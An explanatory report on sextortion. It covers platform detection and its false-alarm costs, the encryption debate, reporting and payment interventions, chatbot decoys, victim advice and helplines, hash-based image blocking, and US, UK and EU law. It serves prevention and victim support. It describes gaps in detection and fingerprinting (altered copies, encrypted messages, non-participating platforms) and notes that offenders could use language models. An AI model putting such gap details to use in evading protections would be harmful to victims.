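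Automatic blocking would be a bad response to these alarms because the platform would cut off about 100 innocent conversations for each real case of sextortion. Some of those conversations would probably belong to victims quoting a threat to ask for help.

Showing a warning is a better response to the same alarm. About 10,000 people would see an unnecessary warning and lose a few seconds each, and a warning would appear in 99 conversations where it was needed. It should explain how sextortion works and where to find help, without accusing anyone. If platforms send these warnings too often, however, users will learn to ignore them.

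Human review falls between the two. At five minutes per flagged conversation, reviewing the whole batch would take about 840 hours, or eight and a half hours for each real case. Reviewers would also read some 10,000 private conversations between people who had done nothing wrong. At the same rates, a platform with a billion conversations would need 84,000 hours of review.

Review becomes much more practical if the platform also checks for a second sign, such as whether the account has recently contacted many strangers. Suppose this is true of 90% of the blackmailers the classifier flagged but only 1% of the innocent users it flagged. About 89 real cases and 100 false alarms would remain, so nearly half of the accounts under review would involve sextortion. The platform could then justify limiting an account while someone reviewed it.

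User reports help even more. If users reported 1,000 conversations and 100 were sextortion, the same classifier would flag 99 of those 100 and about one harmless conversation. Companies therefore have good reason to run their tools on reported messages. But the report usually comes after the threat, and in Thorn's 2024 survey only 24% of young victims had reported the offender to a platform.

### The dispute over encryption

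Meta finished making end-to-end encryption the default on Facebook Messenger in 2024, but it ended encryption on Instagram on 8 May 2026. Instagram users had previously been able to switch it on. Wicho (2026) noted in *Instagram se baja los pantalones y eliminará el cifrado* that the option had never been available in many places, and that the official explanation for ending it was low use. AGENCIAFE's *Instagram ya no tiene el cifrado de extremo a extremo* (2026) confirmed in June that the option was gone.

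Meta can therefore analyse private messages on Instagram, but on Messenger and WhatsApp it can analyse only those that users report. eSafety has urged Meta to use its language tools on Instagram's private messages now that encryption is no longer an obstacle. Most Instagram conversations were already unencrypted, though, so Meta could have done much of this earlier.

Child-protection groups argue that encryption prevents messaging companies, the only organisations able to notice abuse, from seeing and reporting it. NCMEC told the AP that wider use of encryption had contributed to a 19% drop in reports in 2024.

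The drop is evidence that NCMEC stopped receiving reports of some abuse, but it doesn't measure hidden sextortion, because it covers far more than blackmail and encryption was only one of its causes. Reports of financial sextortion rose by about 35% in the same year. Victims can still report an encrypted conversation, and a blackmail victim has more reason to do so than someone who trades abuse images with a willing partner.

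FRONTLINE concludes that steps some major platforms have taken to increase privacy "have only made teens more vulnerable". However, the investigation's most striking figures are for TikTok, which doesn't have end-to-end encryption. TikTok's share of sextortion reports rose sharply in data from Canada's Cybertip.ca hotline, which the AP obtained and Cengiz repeats.

| Year | Sextortion reports to Cybertip.ca that named TikTok |
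|---|---|
| 2023 | 2% |
| 2025 | 27% |
| 2026 | 33% |

TikTok became the platform victims named most often this year. The AP links this to TikTok letting users send each other pictures, which began in 2025. The link is plausible because the change let offenders make contact and obtain images in the same place. But the figures are shares of all reports, so TikTok's share could also rise if offenders moved away from other platforms. Without a figure for 2024, we also can't tell how much of the increase came before the change.

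TikTok replied that its messaging is less attractive to criminals because it lacks end-to-end encryption, but the Canadian figures suggest that this hasn't deterred many of them. TikTok's experience is much stronger evidence for limiting who can send pictures to teenagers than it is against encryption.

According to the Daily Sitka Sentinel, Meta told the AP that it knew about the child-safety concerns and waited to encrypt Messenger until it had developed safety features that work with encryption. Meta also makes more reports to NCMEC than any other company.

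Privacy advocates object to weakening encryption for everyone to catch a small number of criminals. Lovejoy (2026) makes that case in the title of *Instagram encryption U-turn leaves us all more vulnerable*, and Wicho sees Instagram's reversal as another broken promise about privacy. GadgetBond's *Meta's new Direct app raises fresh privacy questions* (2026) lists the reversal among the reasons to be cautious about Meta's latest app.

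Encryption can also help prevent sextortion. If a company can open its users' intimate pictures, so can a dishonest employee or a hacker who gets into its servers, and either could use the pictures for blackmail. Encryption also protects people who might be in danger if their conversations became known, such as a gay teenager in a hostile country or a woman planning to leave a violent husband.

On-device checks are a compromise between safety and privacy if the warning stays on the phone. If the system instead reported suspected pictures to the company or the police, each false alarm would send an innocent person's intimate photograph to strangers. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a system that checked a billion innocent pictures would wrongly report a million of them. A government could also later demand that the system search for other things.

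Platforms can limit contact, detect suspicious accounts, warn about nudity and accept reports without reading anyone's messages. Encryption prevents them from searching conversations for threats and keeping a readable record that could help the police, which is a real loss for victims who never report. But several companies weren't searching even the conversations they could read, so removing encryption wouldn't by itself protect anyone.

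### Reporting the threat and warning other platforms

Victims can report encrypted messages because their phones can send the company a readable copy. But some services make the reporting button hard to find.

iMessage users could report only pictures that Apple's nudity check had detected, so a victim might have to send the company his own nude photograph. If the offender had obtained the picture elsewhere, or was bluffing about having one, the victim had nothing to report, and nothing prompted Apple to look at the offender's account. Discord users could not report abuse from within voice and video calls. Google Messages received no reports of child sexual exploitation worldwide during the period, which seems more likely to reflect its long reporting form than an absence of abuse.

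A good report button would have a category for threats to share intimate images, accept a written threat as enough, without a picture, and take only a few taps. The company should also answer quickly, because a victim may have only an hour to meet a demand.

Differences in how platforms report sextortion affect what NCMEC sees. In its research on financial sextortion, Thorn found that Instagram had submitted a clear majority of the sextortion reports, and worried that other platforms were under-reporting. A high number of reports may therefore reflect a company's efforts to detect abuse. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* gives over 486,000 reports of inappropriate interactions with children in three months, but that category combines enticement with trafficking and other offences. A separate count for sextortion would make it easier to judge whether Meta's safeguards were working.

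Companies also need to tell one another about offenders who change services. The Tech Coalition runs a programme called Lantern, through which members share signals about accounts and activity that break their rules on child sexual exploitation. Other members can then check whether the same person is active on their own services. For example, if Instagram removed an account for blackmailing a boy and shared its phone number, a messaging company could look for an account with the same number.

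Google began contributing more information to Lantern in the second half of 2025, which eSafety counts as an improvement. But the programme concerns children, and men aged 18 to 24 made 803 of the complaints to eSafety in that period, more than any other group. A false alarm shared through Lantern could also shut an innocent person out of several services, so each company should examine its own evidence before it closes an account.

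### What the eSafety Commissioner wants

In eSafety's announcement of the third report, Commissioner Julie Inman Grant asked for better ways to report abuse and faster responses to victims, as well as language analysis. She also said it "beggars belief" that companies hadn't made more use of on-device tools they could buy from other firms.

Digital Watch's *Australia’s regulator warns of growing AI-powered sextortion threat* lists further requests from the regulator, eSafety, including classifiers, accessible blocking tools, quick removal of images and signal sharing between platforms. eSafety accepts that encryption makes detection harder. It wants companies to use their tools wherever messages aren't encrypted and to rely on behaviour and user reports elsewhere.

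A company could meet eSafety's demand for a sextortion reporting category within weeks, and it is hard to see a good argument against doing so. The demand for language analysis needs more care. The regulator calls the technology "readily available", but a company would still have to decide how many false alarms to accept and who should read the flagged conversations. eSafety would strengthen its case by asking companies to publish error rates along with the number of accounts they remove.

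Even so, the report may already have had some effect. Earlier reports prompted companies to explain their gaps publicly every six months, and eSafety recorded several improvements from one report to the next. But most of these concerned known abuse images, which are easier to detect than a new threat.

### Stopping the money

Payment companies can still intervene when messaging platforms fail to detect sextortion. The AP found that scammers move victims' money quickly across borders using gift cards and the PayPal accounts of money mules, people who receive and pass on criminal money. PayPal told the AP that it invests extensively in systems to disrupt suspicious activity and had deleted three mule accounts that the reporters identified.

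The case shows that blackmailers depend on ordinary financial services, which keep records and can freeze money. Three accounts are too few to judge how well PayPal's controls work.

Payment patterns are a better warning sign of sextortion than payment size. A company could look for an account that suddenly receives small sums from unrelated teenagers, or a teenager who makes several payments to a new recipient in one night. The amounts vary widely. Cybertip.ca has seen demands from $9, which was all one young person had in the bank, to $7,500, and offenders sometimes accept less from a victim who can't pay.

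Briefly delaying a payment could help even when the company isn't sure it involves extortion. The delay would give a frightened teenager time to talk to someone, and a legitimate payment would still arrive. Gift cards are harder to control because an offender needs only the code, which he can spend or sell at once. Shops can limit how many cards a person buys and display a warning beside them, but most people who buy several cards want them as presents.

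Canada's financial intelligence agency, Fintrac, has issued an alert listing indicators of online child exploitation, according to paNOW, a Canadian news site. Such guidance lets a bank recognise a pattern it could not otherwise make sense of. Banks that freeze a money mule's account should also remember that the mule may be an earlier victim who is acting under threat and needs help.

### Chatbots that waste offenders' time

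Like *Victim as a Service*, *The Imitation Game* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used language models as decoys. Its system found suspected sellers of illicit video sex chats on Telegram, started conversations while posing as a curious customer and tried to learn how they took payment. Criminals sometimes record such chats and use the recordings for blackmail.

The system searched 98 Telegram groups, identified 120 suspected sellers and contacted 53 of them. Fifteen never answered, eight broke off early and 30 carried on naturally. These 30 revealed 62 payment details, most commonly for a cryptocurrency tied to the US dollar (24%), WeChat Pay (23%) and Alipay (19%). About 42% of the details were inside images, so the system needed software that reads text in pictures, and a filter that examined only typed messages would have missed them.

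The payment details are the most useful result, because a payment company could investigate an account before the next victim sends money to it. The evidence that the chatbot passed as human is weaker. The median conversation lasted only three rounds, and a seller has little reason to question a customer who asks about the price. *The Imitation Game* counts a natural conversation as a success, but a seller who suspected a bot might have continued, hoping to be paid.

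Sextortion would be a harder test for the decoy system. The sellers were advertising, whereas a blackmailer chooses his target and soon asks for a nude picture. A decoy can't send a real person's picture, and one posing as a child would raise legal and ethical problems that only the police can handle. To avoid harming anyone, researchers also read every message before the system sent it, which limited how many conversations it could hold.

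Yao and colleagues hope that decoys could eventually make these crimes less profitable. If half of the accounts that answered a blackmailer were chatbots, half of his conversations could never lead to payment. That would waste much of the time of an offender who types every message himself, but one who used a language model could start more conversations to compensate, and the platform would then carry conversations between two chatbots. Decoys are therefore likely to be more useful for finding offenders' accounts than for wasting offenders' time.

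## What helps a person who is being threatened?

A victim of sextortion should stop paying, send no more pictures, save the messages, report and block the offender, and tell someone they trust. Free services can also keep copies of the picture off some large platforms. There is little direct evidence on how well each step works, but the reasons behind them are sound. Shame is often the biggest obstacle because it keeps victims from asking for help.

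### The first steps

NCMEC, the FBI and eSafety recommend nearly the same steps. IWF focuses on getting children's images blocked and removed, and refers children to other organisations for support.

1. Send no money and no more pictures. A payment shows the offender that the threats work, and another picture gives him more to threaten with. NCMEC tells children to get help before deciding whether to pay, so that someone calmer can help them think.
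2. Save the evidence. eSafety's *Dealing with sexual extortion* recommends screenshots of the threats and the offender's profile, along with usernames, dates and any bank account or phone number. Police and platforms can use these details to look for him.
3. Report the account to the platform, and the crime to the police or a national reporting service. Closing the account may also protect other people he is blackmailing.
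4. Block him, but don't delete the messages or your own account. Blocking stops the flow of threats, while deleting destroys evidence. eSafety says victims can deactivate an account temporarily, and suggests asking friends to block the offender too.
5. Tell someone. This can happen at any point, and a frightened teenager may find the other steps much easier with an adult beside them.

*I AM A VICTIM OF SEXTORTION, WHAT CAN I DO?*, a sheet from the ICAC Task Force, which investigates crimes against children in the US, says screenshots should show the messages but not the sexual pictures. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, a US nonprofit, also warns against forwarding sexual images of minors. For example, a parent who emails such an image to a school as proof creates another copy.

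The organisations differ on when to block the person making the threat. eSafety puts evidence and reporting first. NCMEC's advice for parents starts with blocking, although its main sextortion page puts reporting first. The FBI's *Financial sextortion poster for emailing* starts with going to a trusted adult. Teach Us Consent's *From leaked nudes to explicit deepfakes* suggests muting the person and blocking them only if eSafety or the police advise it, but that advice is for cases where someone has already shared the images.

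When the offender is a stranger, it usually makes sense for the victim to spend a few minutes taking screenshots before blocking him, because the profile may be harder to find afterward. A victim who has already blocked the offender hasn't ruined the case, and shouldn't unblock him to collect more evidence.

Blocking an offender who is a current or former partner may be dangerous, because they could respond with violence. The Conversation recommends that victims in this situation first speak to a domestic violence specialist, who can help them decide what is safest.

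Some blackmailers have no picture. eSafety describes messages claiming that someone has found nude images on the victim's device. Some include a real password as proof, but the sender usually has no access to the device. The victim should not pay, and should change any password the message includes wherever they still use it.

### Where to get help

| Country | Under 18 | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| United States | NCMEC, 1-800-843-5678 | FBI, 1-800-225-5324 (also takes reports about minors) |
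| United Kingdom | Childline and Report Remove | Revenge Porn Helpline, police |
| Australia | Australian Centre to Counter Child Exploitation | eSafety |
| Canada | Cybertip.ca | Local police |

Anyone in immediate danger, including from thoughts of suicide, should call emergency services: 911 in the United States and Canada, 999 in the United Kingdom or 000 in Australia. People in the United States can also call or text 988, or text THORN to 741741 to reach a trained counsellor.

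Police in England and Wales opened an online reporting service for intimate image abuse in February 2026 (Jacques, 2026, *New online reporting service for victims of intimate image abuse*). The service also includes advice on removing images and preserving evidence. In August 2026, the FBI asked people to use a separate online form if someone had broken into their accounts and posted sexual images of them. The form has questions about how the offender got the images, where they appeared and whether the victim was under 18 in them.

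### What happens after a victim pays

Two studies give very different figures for how often demands continue after a victim pays. In CyberTipline reports analyzed by Thorn and NCMEC, 27% of victims who mentioned paying also described further demands. The true share is probably higher, because a victim who reports an hour after paying doesn't yet know whether more demands will follow. Only about 9% of the reports described any effect on the victim.

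The other source, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *An Analysis of Financial Sextortion Victim Posts Published on r/Sextortion*, covers more than 6,500 posts on a public forum. According to Thorn, a large majority of victims in that research said the threats continued after they paid. This sample has the opposite problem, since people whose blackmailer has disappeared have less reason to post.

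The FBI also warns that offenders often release the pictures even after receiving payment (Smith, 2026, *FBI WARNS ABOUT THE DANGERS OF SEXTORTION SCHEMES AGAINST MINORS*). The warning includes no figures, and other evidence suggests that financial blackmailers publish the images less often than it implies. Of 1,837 CyberTipline reports that named a platform where the offender threatened to post the images, 102 (6%) confirmed that the offender had shared them, though some offenders may have done so later.

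Figures from Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline, which supports adults, are consistent with this. In its 2025 annual report, 83% of men said the perpetrator was a criminal gang. The helpline reported an average of 0.13 images per man for removal, so at most about one man in eight had a picture that the helpline found and reported. For women, the average was 10.9 images, and the perpetrator was most often a current or former partner. These figures might not include pictures sent privately to a victim's family.

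None of this shows whether paying makes release more or less likely, because nobody has compared victims who paid with similar victims who refused. But in most cases where a victim pays a stranger, the stranger probably wouldn't have released the images even without payment.

eSafety's *Lifting the veil on sextortion* says contact eventually stops if the target refuses to pay, blocks the offender and ignores further approaches. The Canadian teenager's experience fits this, since the demands ended after he stopped answering. It would still be wrong to promise a victim that nobody will see the picture. When offenders in the CyberTipline reports did share images, they tended to send them to close friends and family. A victim can warn a few of these people not to open or forward anything from a stranger.

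Victims who have paid should contact their bank at once. Cybertip.ca advises checking whether the offender has collected the payment and, if not, cancelling it quickly.

### Companies that charge for help

Some companies offer to trace or stop a blackmailer for a fee. The FBI's *For-Profit Companies Charging Sextortion Victims for Assistance and Using Deceptive Tactics* describes one that took $5,000 from a minor after telling the child that they would be unable to go to college or get a job and that their parents would lose their jobs. Another company charged a boy $2,000 and, when he declined further services, told him that the blackmailer now wanted $5,000. He then paid the company another $3,200.

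Some firms that charge sextortion victims for help exploit the same fear as the blackmailer, and the FBI has limited evidence that some are involved in the sextortion itself. Some sell "cease and desist" orders, which have no legal force. Warning signs include upfront fees, pressure to sign a contract and advice not to contact the police. Law enforcement and nonprofit services don't charge victims.

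### How a fingerprint can block a picture

A victim can stop some platforms from accepting a picture without showing it to them. NCMEC's Take It Down does this for images of people under 18:

1. The victim selects the picture on their own phone or computer.
2. Software on the device calculates the picture's hash, or fingerprint. The picture stays where it is.
3. NCMEC adds the hash to a list that it shares with participating platforms.
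4. When someone uploads a picture to one of these platforms, the platform calculates its hash and compares it with the list.
5. If the two match, the platform can block or remove the copy.

In a simple kind of fingerprint, software shrinks the picture to 64 grey squares, then writes 1 for each square lighter than average and 0 for each darker one. A smaller copy of the same picture gives almost the same 64 digits, so the platform can count two fingerprints as a match if only a few digits differ. Nobody could recreate the photograph from those digits. Real services use more sophisticated calculations.

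| Service | For whom | Who sees the picture | Examples of platforms or help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down | People who were under 18 in the image | Nobody at the service | Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Yubo, OnlyFans, Pornhub |
| Report Remove | Under-18s in the UK | IWF analysts | Blocking and removal, with support from Childline |
| StopNCII | Adults | Nobody at the service | Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Bumble, OnlyFans, Reddit |

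Report Remove requires more from a child, who has to let a trained analyst see the picture, but the analyst can look for copies already online and notice signs of blackmail. IWF can then alert Childline, which can offer the child tailored support.

All three services can work before the offender has posted anything, which takes away part of his threat. But there are several gaps:

- An altered copy may have a different fingerprint. IWF often sees blackmailers' versions with threats or accusations written across the picture. If a victim has received one of these, it makes sense to submit it as well as the original.
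- Private messages can escape the check, especially with end-to-end encryption. The services can't stop an offender from sending a picture directly to a victim's mother.
- Platforms that don't take part won't check the list. eSafety's examples don't include WhatsApp or Telegram, where Australian victims most often receive threats.
- The victim needs a copy. Someone whose webcam the offender secretly recorded may never have had one, and someone who panics and deletes every picture may lose the chance to make a fingerprint.

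Use of the British services is growing. According to IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online ‘sextortion’*, analysts confirmed child sexual abuse imagery in 1,175 Report Remove cases in 2025, 83% more than in 2024. About a third of these (394) involved sextortion. SWGfL, the charity that runs the Revenge Porn Helpline, says that in 2025 the helpline received 24,786 reports from adults and reported 20,841 images to platforms, more than 94% of which were removed. That removal rate is a good result for images already online, but it doesn't measure how many uploads fingerprints prevented.

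The US Federal Trade Commission runs a separate portal with the same name as NCMEC's Take It Down service. The FTC's portal concerns platforms' legal duty to remove reported images within 48 hours.

### What keeps victims silent

Embarrassment has become a more common reason for children to tell no one about an online sexual interaction. In Thorn's late-2025 survey of 9- to 17-year-olds, 20% of those who had such an interaction told no one. This category includes sexual messages and requests for nudes, so it is much broader than sextortion. Of the children who told no one, 45% said they were embarrassed and worried about being judged, up 28 percentage points since 2020. Another 32% feared trouble with their family, and 22% felt at least partly to blame. Fewer than 100 children answered this question, so the figures are approximate.

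Children who are being threatened still have some reason to expect blame from their peers. When Thorn asked who was at fault if a nude picture got out, 35% of all the children surveyed put all or most of the blame on the person in it, down from 49% in 2019.

NCMEC adds that boys may feel more embarrassed. Many children also expect their parents to take away their phone. A parent who does this in anger confirms the child's fear and cuts the child off from friends who could help.

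Children are more likely to use a platform's safety tools than to tell someone what happened. In Thorn's survey, 87% of those who had an online sexual interaction blocked, muted or reported the person, while only 46% told a friend or a trusted adult. More of them blocked the person (75%) than reported them (53%). One 14-year-old boy explained that reporting makes you a "snitch". Platforms could help by making it clear that reports are anonymous, which 79% of children said would make them more likely to report someone.

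Parents matter a great deal once a child tells someone about the threat. Among the public's sextortion reports to NCMEC in which the reporter's relationship to the child is known, 94% come from the child or a parent, and NCMEC says children submit most of these. Teachers, friends and other relatives file very few. They may be sending families to NCMEC instead, but some probably don't know they can report a case themselves.

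eSafety (2025) advises parents to reassure the child, believe them and concentrate on what to do next. Questions about why the child sent the picture can wait. The National Cybersecurity Alliance suggests telling children before anything happens that they won't be in trouble if they ask for help. A parent who says this has to mean it, because a punishment would teach the child not to ask again.

### Asking a chatbot

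Some children now tell AI chatbots about these problems or ask them for advice. In Thorn's survey, 15% of those who had an online sexual interaction did so, compared with 7% of those who were bullied or made uncomfortable online. The 15% is only about 40 children, and Thorn didn't report a separate figure for sextortion.

A frightened child may turn to a chatbot first, because it is available at any hour and can't look shocked. But children seem to want people to handle serious matters. In the same survey, 71% said they would be more likely to report someone to a platform if a human would deal with the report, and only 39% if an AI program would.

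Thorn didn't test what the chatbots told these children, and its report notes that less is known about the quality of the support. In Thorn's *As AI becomes part of kids’ response to online harm* (2026), research director Amanda Goharian asks whether the tools are designed to "help young people turn to trusted adults". Judging by the advice above, a good answer to a sextortion victim would:

- begin by saying that the blackmailer is to blame, and that the victim shouldn't pay or send anything else;
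- ask whether the victim is safe and has thought about suicide, and give a crisis line if needed;
- find out the victim's age and country, and whether the offender is a stranger or someone they know, because the right service depends on all three;
- explain how to save the messages, report the account and block it, a step at a time;
- offer the right fingerprinting service, without asking to see the picture;
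- help the victim decide whom to tell, and what to say.

A chatbot can be better than a leaflet at helping a victim tell someone about the threat. A boy who can't face saying it aloud could ask for help writing a two-line text to his sister. A chatbot shouldn't help him negotiate with the blackmailer, though, because each reply keeps the conversation going. It also shouldn't promise that the picture will stay private, or recommend a company that charges for help.

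Developers could test a chatbot's replies using invented victims, such as a 13-year-old who has sent a second picture, a student who has already paid, and a woman whose husband is threatening her. Advice to block the offender immediately might be right for the student but dangerous for the woman. Counsellors should grade the replies, since a reply can contain every correct step and still sound cold or accusing.

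### Do awareness programmes work?

There is plenty of educational material on sextortion but little evidence of its effect. NCMEC offers videos, lesson plans and posters through its NetSmartz programme, and eSafety has a toolkit for schools. In June 2026, eSafety also launched a campaign that uses generative AI to show what blackmailers would say if they were honest. eSafety's announcement reports no test of whether young men who saw the campaign became harder to deceive or quicker to seek help.

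The number of reports doesn't show whether a campaign works, because a good campaign may also persuade more victims to report. eSafety expected reports to grow as more people learned about its service.

In Thorn's surveys, the share of children who thought it was normal for people their age to share nudes fell from 27% in 2019 to 17% in 2025, and fewer children now blame the person in a leaked picture. School lessons may have contributed, but so may news coverage, parents or friends' experiences.

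Lessons that warn against sending nudes can make it harder for victims to speak up. In a video on the NSW Government page *Don't be sextorted*, a boy who shares one photo learns "the hard way" that his digital footprint is forever. A pupil who has already sent a picture may conclude that he has done something foolish and permanent. The page lists places to get help, but that advice should be as memorable as the warning. Lessons also need to cover fake images.

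Some definitions of sextortion leave victims out. The FBI release that Smith reprints describes it as something an adult does to a person under 18. A girl whose classmate is blackmailing her, or a 19-year-old student, might decide that the advice doesn't apply to them.

Schools could test the lessons by having a randomly chosen group of schools start them a year before the others. Some months later, they could ask pupils who had received a threat whether they paid and how long they waited before telling someone. This would be more useful than a quiz after the lessons, which would show only whether pupils remembered the warning signs.

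## What does the law require and punish?

Threatening to publish someone's intimate images is a crime in the United States and in England and Wales, even if the image is fake or the offender never carries out the threat. American platforms must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. Laws on AI systems are newer and mostly concern pictures. None of those described here clearly makes a company liable for a message its model wrote for a blackmailer.

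### Threats under American law

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of someone online without their consent, or to threaten to do so. A threat counts if its purpose is "intimidation, coercion, extortion, or to create mental distress", so the offender doesn't have to ask for money.

The Act also covers "digital forgeries", which are intimate images of identifiable people made or altered with AI or other software. An image counts as a forgery only if a reasonable person couldn't tell it from a real picture, so a crude fake may fall outside the Act even if it frightens a teenager who only glances at it.

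| Maximum prison term | Adult victim | Victim under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a real image or a digital forgery | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a real image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a digital forgery | 18 months | 30 months |

The lower maximum for threats involving fakes is hard to justify, because a victim may fear a convincing fake as much as a photograph.

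Under the Act, sending a picture to one person isn't consent to its publication. Agreement obtained through fraud or coercion isn't consent either. The law therefore still protects a boy who sent a nude to a man posing as a girl.

The Act doesn't define "publish", so a court may have to decide whether a private message to a victim's mother counts. Courts must order restitution when an offender publishes an image, but the restitution rule doesn't mention threats. A victim who paid $2,000 and whose image was never published would need to rely on other laws to get the money back.

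The new offences exclude images that already count as child pornography under federal law. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact* explains that the Act fills a gap by covering pictures of minors that don't meet that definition. Prosecutors can use older and much harsher laws when an offender coerces a child into making sexual images.

Three southern Ohio cases reported by the Justice Department show how widely sentences vary. A 23-year-old who sextorted more than 25 victims, including girls at his high school, received 27 years (*Columbus man sentenced to 27 years in prison*). A 53-year-old who coerced girls into making nude images and videos received 26 years (*Middletown man who pretended to be teenage boy sentenced to 26 years*). A man who blackmailed gay and bisexual men he had targeted on dating apps received 51 months (*Columbus man sentenced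 to more than 4 years in prison for cyberstalking*). The victims' ages probably explain much of the difference, since federal law punishes the sexual exploitation of children far more severely than the blackmail of adults.

### The first convictions under the Act

The first person convicted under the Act, James Strahler of Ohio, was sentenced to 15 years in September 2026. Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that one woman and her mother received 31 calls and texts from him in nine days, including AI-made pictures of the woman in sexual acts with male relatives, extortion, and threats of sexual assault. He had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*.

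Strahler also admitted cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. These offences probably account for most of the sentence. Local police had first charged him with misdemeanours. After his release he kept harassing his victims, and more women came forward before the FBI arrested him.

By July 2026, federal prosecutors had won three cases involving manipulated images, each against a defendant who had targeted several women. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) summarises a report by the news site Court Watch, which doubted that the Act would work as well against isolated abuse, such as a former boyfriend who makes one fake. The doubt is reasonable because federal prosecutors can take only a small share of cases and are less likely to notice one with a single victim.

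State law matters more in such cases. Almost every state has criminal rules on deepfakes, according to *Take It Down Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement* (2026) from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Ohio still had none when Strahler went to prison, although it had made sexual extortion a separate felony in 2025. South Carolina also made it a separate felony, in 2023, with Gavin's Law, named after a teenager who died by suicide after being blackmailed. The law allows up to 20 years in prison when the victim is a minor.

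### Removal within 48 hours

Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to give people a way to request the removal of intimate images published without their consent. A valid request needs four things:

- a signature, which can be electronic;
- enough information to find the image;
- a short statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is non-consensual;
- contact details.

The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. The duty applies to real images and digital forgeries. It covers public services that mainly host what users post, including messages, but not email or internet access providers. National Law Review notes that the Act leaves state takedown laws in place, so victims can use those too.

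This duty helps only after someone has published the picture, so a victim who is still facing a threat needs a fingerprinting service instead.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, enforces the duty. On the first day, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or offer no way to make one. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how victims could use the website once the 48 hours had passed.

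The commission has also written to 15 large companies, including Meta, Snapchat, TikTok, Discord and X, to remind them of their obligations. It sent another 12 letters to "nudify" services that appeared to have no request process, and warned of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026). These letters were warnings, not findings that the companies had broken the law.

The complaint against the nudify services was that victims couldn't ask for images to be removed. A service could fix that and keep making fakes, because the Act doesn't ban the tools themselves. The FTC doesn't appear to have sued any platform under the Act yet, so it is too early to know how well the penalties deter companies.

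The commission has gone further against Digital Forensics Corporation, which it accuses of taking thousands of dollars from individual sextortion victims for services the firm didn't provide. In October, a federal court temporarily halted the firm's business. *FTC Sues Digital Forensics Over Alleged Sextortion Relief Scheme* (2026) reports that the case is continuing. The FTC's suit alleges deceptive promises rather than violations of the Take It Down Act.

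### The duty to report child abuse

American companies must report child sexual exploitation to NCMEC when they become aware of it, but federal law doesn't require them to search for it.

The rule gives companies a reason to look less hard for abuse, because looking harder creates more reporting work. It also does little for adults, because companies have no equivalent duty to report the blackmail of a 19-year-old.

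### The law in England and Wales

England and Wales have a more direct offence. Section 188 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, in force since January 2024, makes it a crime to threaten to share a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state. The offender must either intend the victim, or someone who knows the victim, to fear that the threat will be carried out, or be reckless about whether they will fear this. The maximum sentence is two years.

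Prosecutors don't have to prove that the picture exists. The law therefore covers victims whose blackmailer was bluffing, and police don't need to find a fake on the offender's computer. "Sharing" includes giving or showing the picture to one other person by any means, so a threat to send it to a boy's mother counts.

The offence doesn't require a demand. If the offender demands money, prosecutors can charge him under the Theft Act 1968 with blackmail, which carries up to 14 years in prison.

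Other parts of the Online Safety Act require platforms to assess the risk of illegal content on their services, take proportionate steps to reduce that risk, and remove illegal content quickly once they know about it. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't treat a platform as sharing the pictures its users share, so the criminal offence doesn't apply to the company.

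Parliament went further in 2026 with the Crime and Policing Act, which received Royal Assent on 29 April. The Act imposes a 48-hour takedown duty for intimate images, with personal criminal liability for people who fail to comply, according to *Online Safety* (2026) by the law firm Osborne Clarke. It also creates new offences covering AI tools that generate intimate images.

The most detailed new offence, in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, concerns tools for making child abuse images. A person who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies a program or service "made or adapted" for that purpose could go to prison for up to five years. Company directors would be liable if they agreed to it. The wording would cover a model that an offender had retrained on abuse images, but not normally a general image generator that someone had misused, because nobody made or adapted it for that purpose.

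The official copy of the Act from August 2026 still listed this offence as not in force. Further offences on intimate images in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* were also not in force in July. The day after Royal Assent, uktech.news' *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) described platforms as "now legally required" to meet the 48-hour limit, but many parts of a British law start only when a minister sets a date. A victim or adviser should check that any of these provisions is in force before relying on it.

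The Act will also make it a crime to possess a manual on creating AI child abuse images, according to the Home Office's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. It will do this by extending an older offence that covers guides to abusing children.

### Permission to test AI models

Until now, British law has made it risky to check whether an image model can produce child abuse material, because a tester who succeeded would have created an illegal image. According to the government announcement *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, developers therefore couldn't test for this, and images could be removed only after someone had made and shared them.

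The 2026 Act lets the government authorise organisations to do the testing. These organisations will also be able to check a model's protections against non-consensual intimate images of adults. The Internet Watch Foundation has welcomed the change and offered to act as an independent auditor.

Authorised testing should make image generators safer, but it gives testers access to a very harmful capability, so the government will need to choose them carefully. Testing for coercive text doesn't need authorisation, because a developer can already ask its own chatbot to write a blackmail message without creating an image of anyone.

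### The European Union and Australia

A 2024 EU directive on violence against women and domestic violence requires member states to criminalise sharing intimate material without consent and threatening to share it to coerce someone. The directive covers manipulated images that make a person appear to be engaged in sexual activity, but it is less clear whether it covers a fake nude that shows no such activity. It also refers to making material accessible to the public, which may leave doubt about whether it covers a picture sent to one relative. Member states have until June 2027 to put these rules into national law, so protection still varies between countries.

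A separate proposal to update the EU's law on child sexual abuse would criminalise creating, retraining, possessing or distributing AI models designed to produce CSAM. The EU institutions were still negotiating it in March 2026, according to the Internet Watch Foundation.

EU privacy law normally limits when companies can examine private messages. A temporary regulation from 2021 allowed them to scan voluntarily for CSAM and for adults soliciting children, but it didn't cover the blackmail of adults. It was extended once and was due to end in April 2026, so scanning that depends on it needs a further extension to continue past that date.

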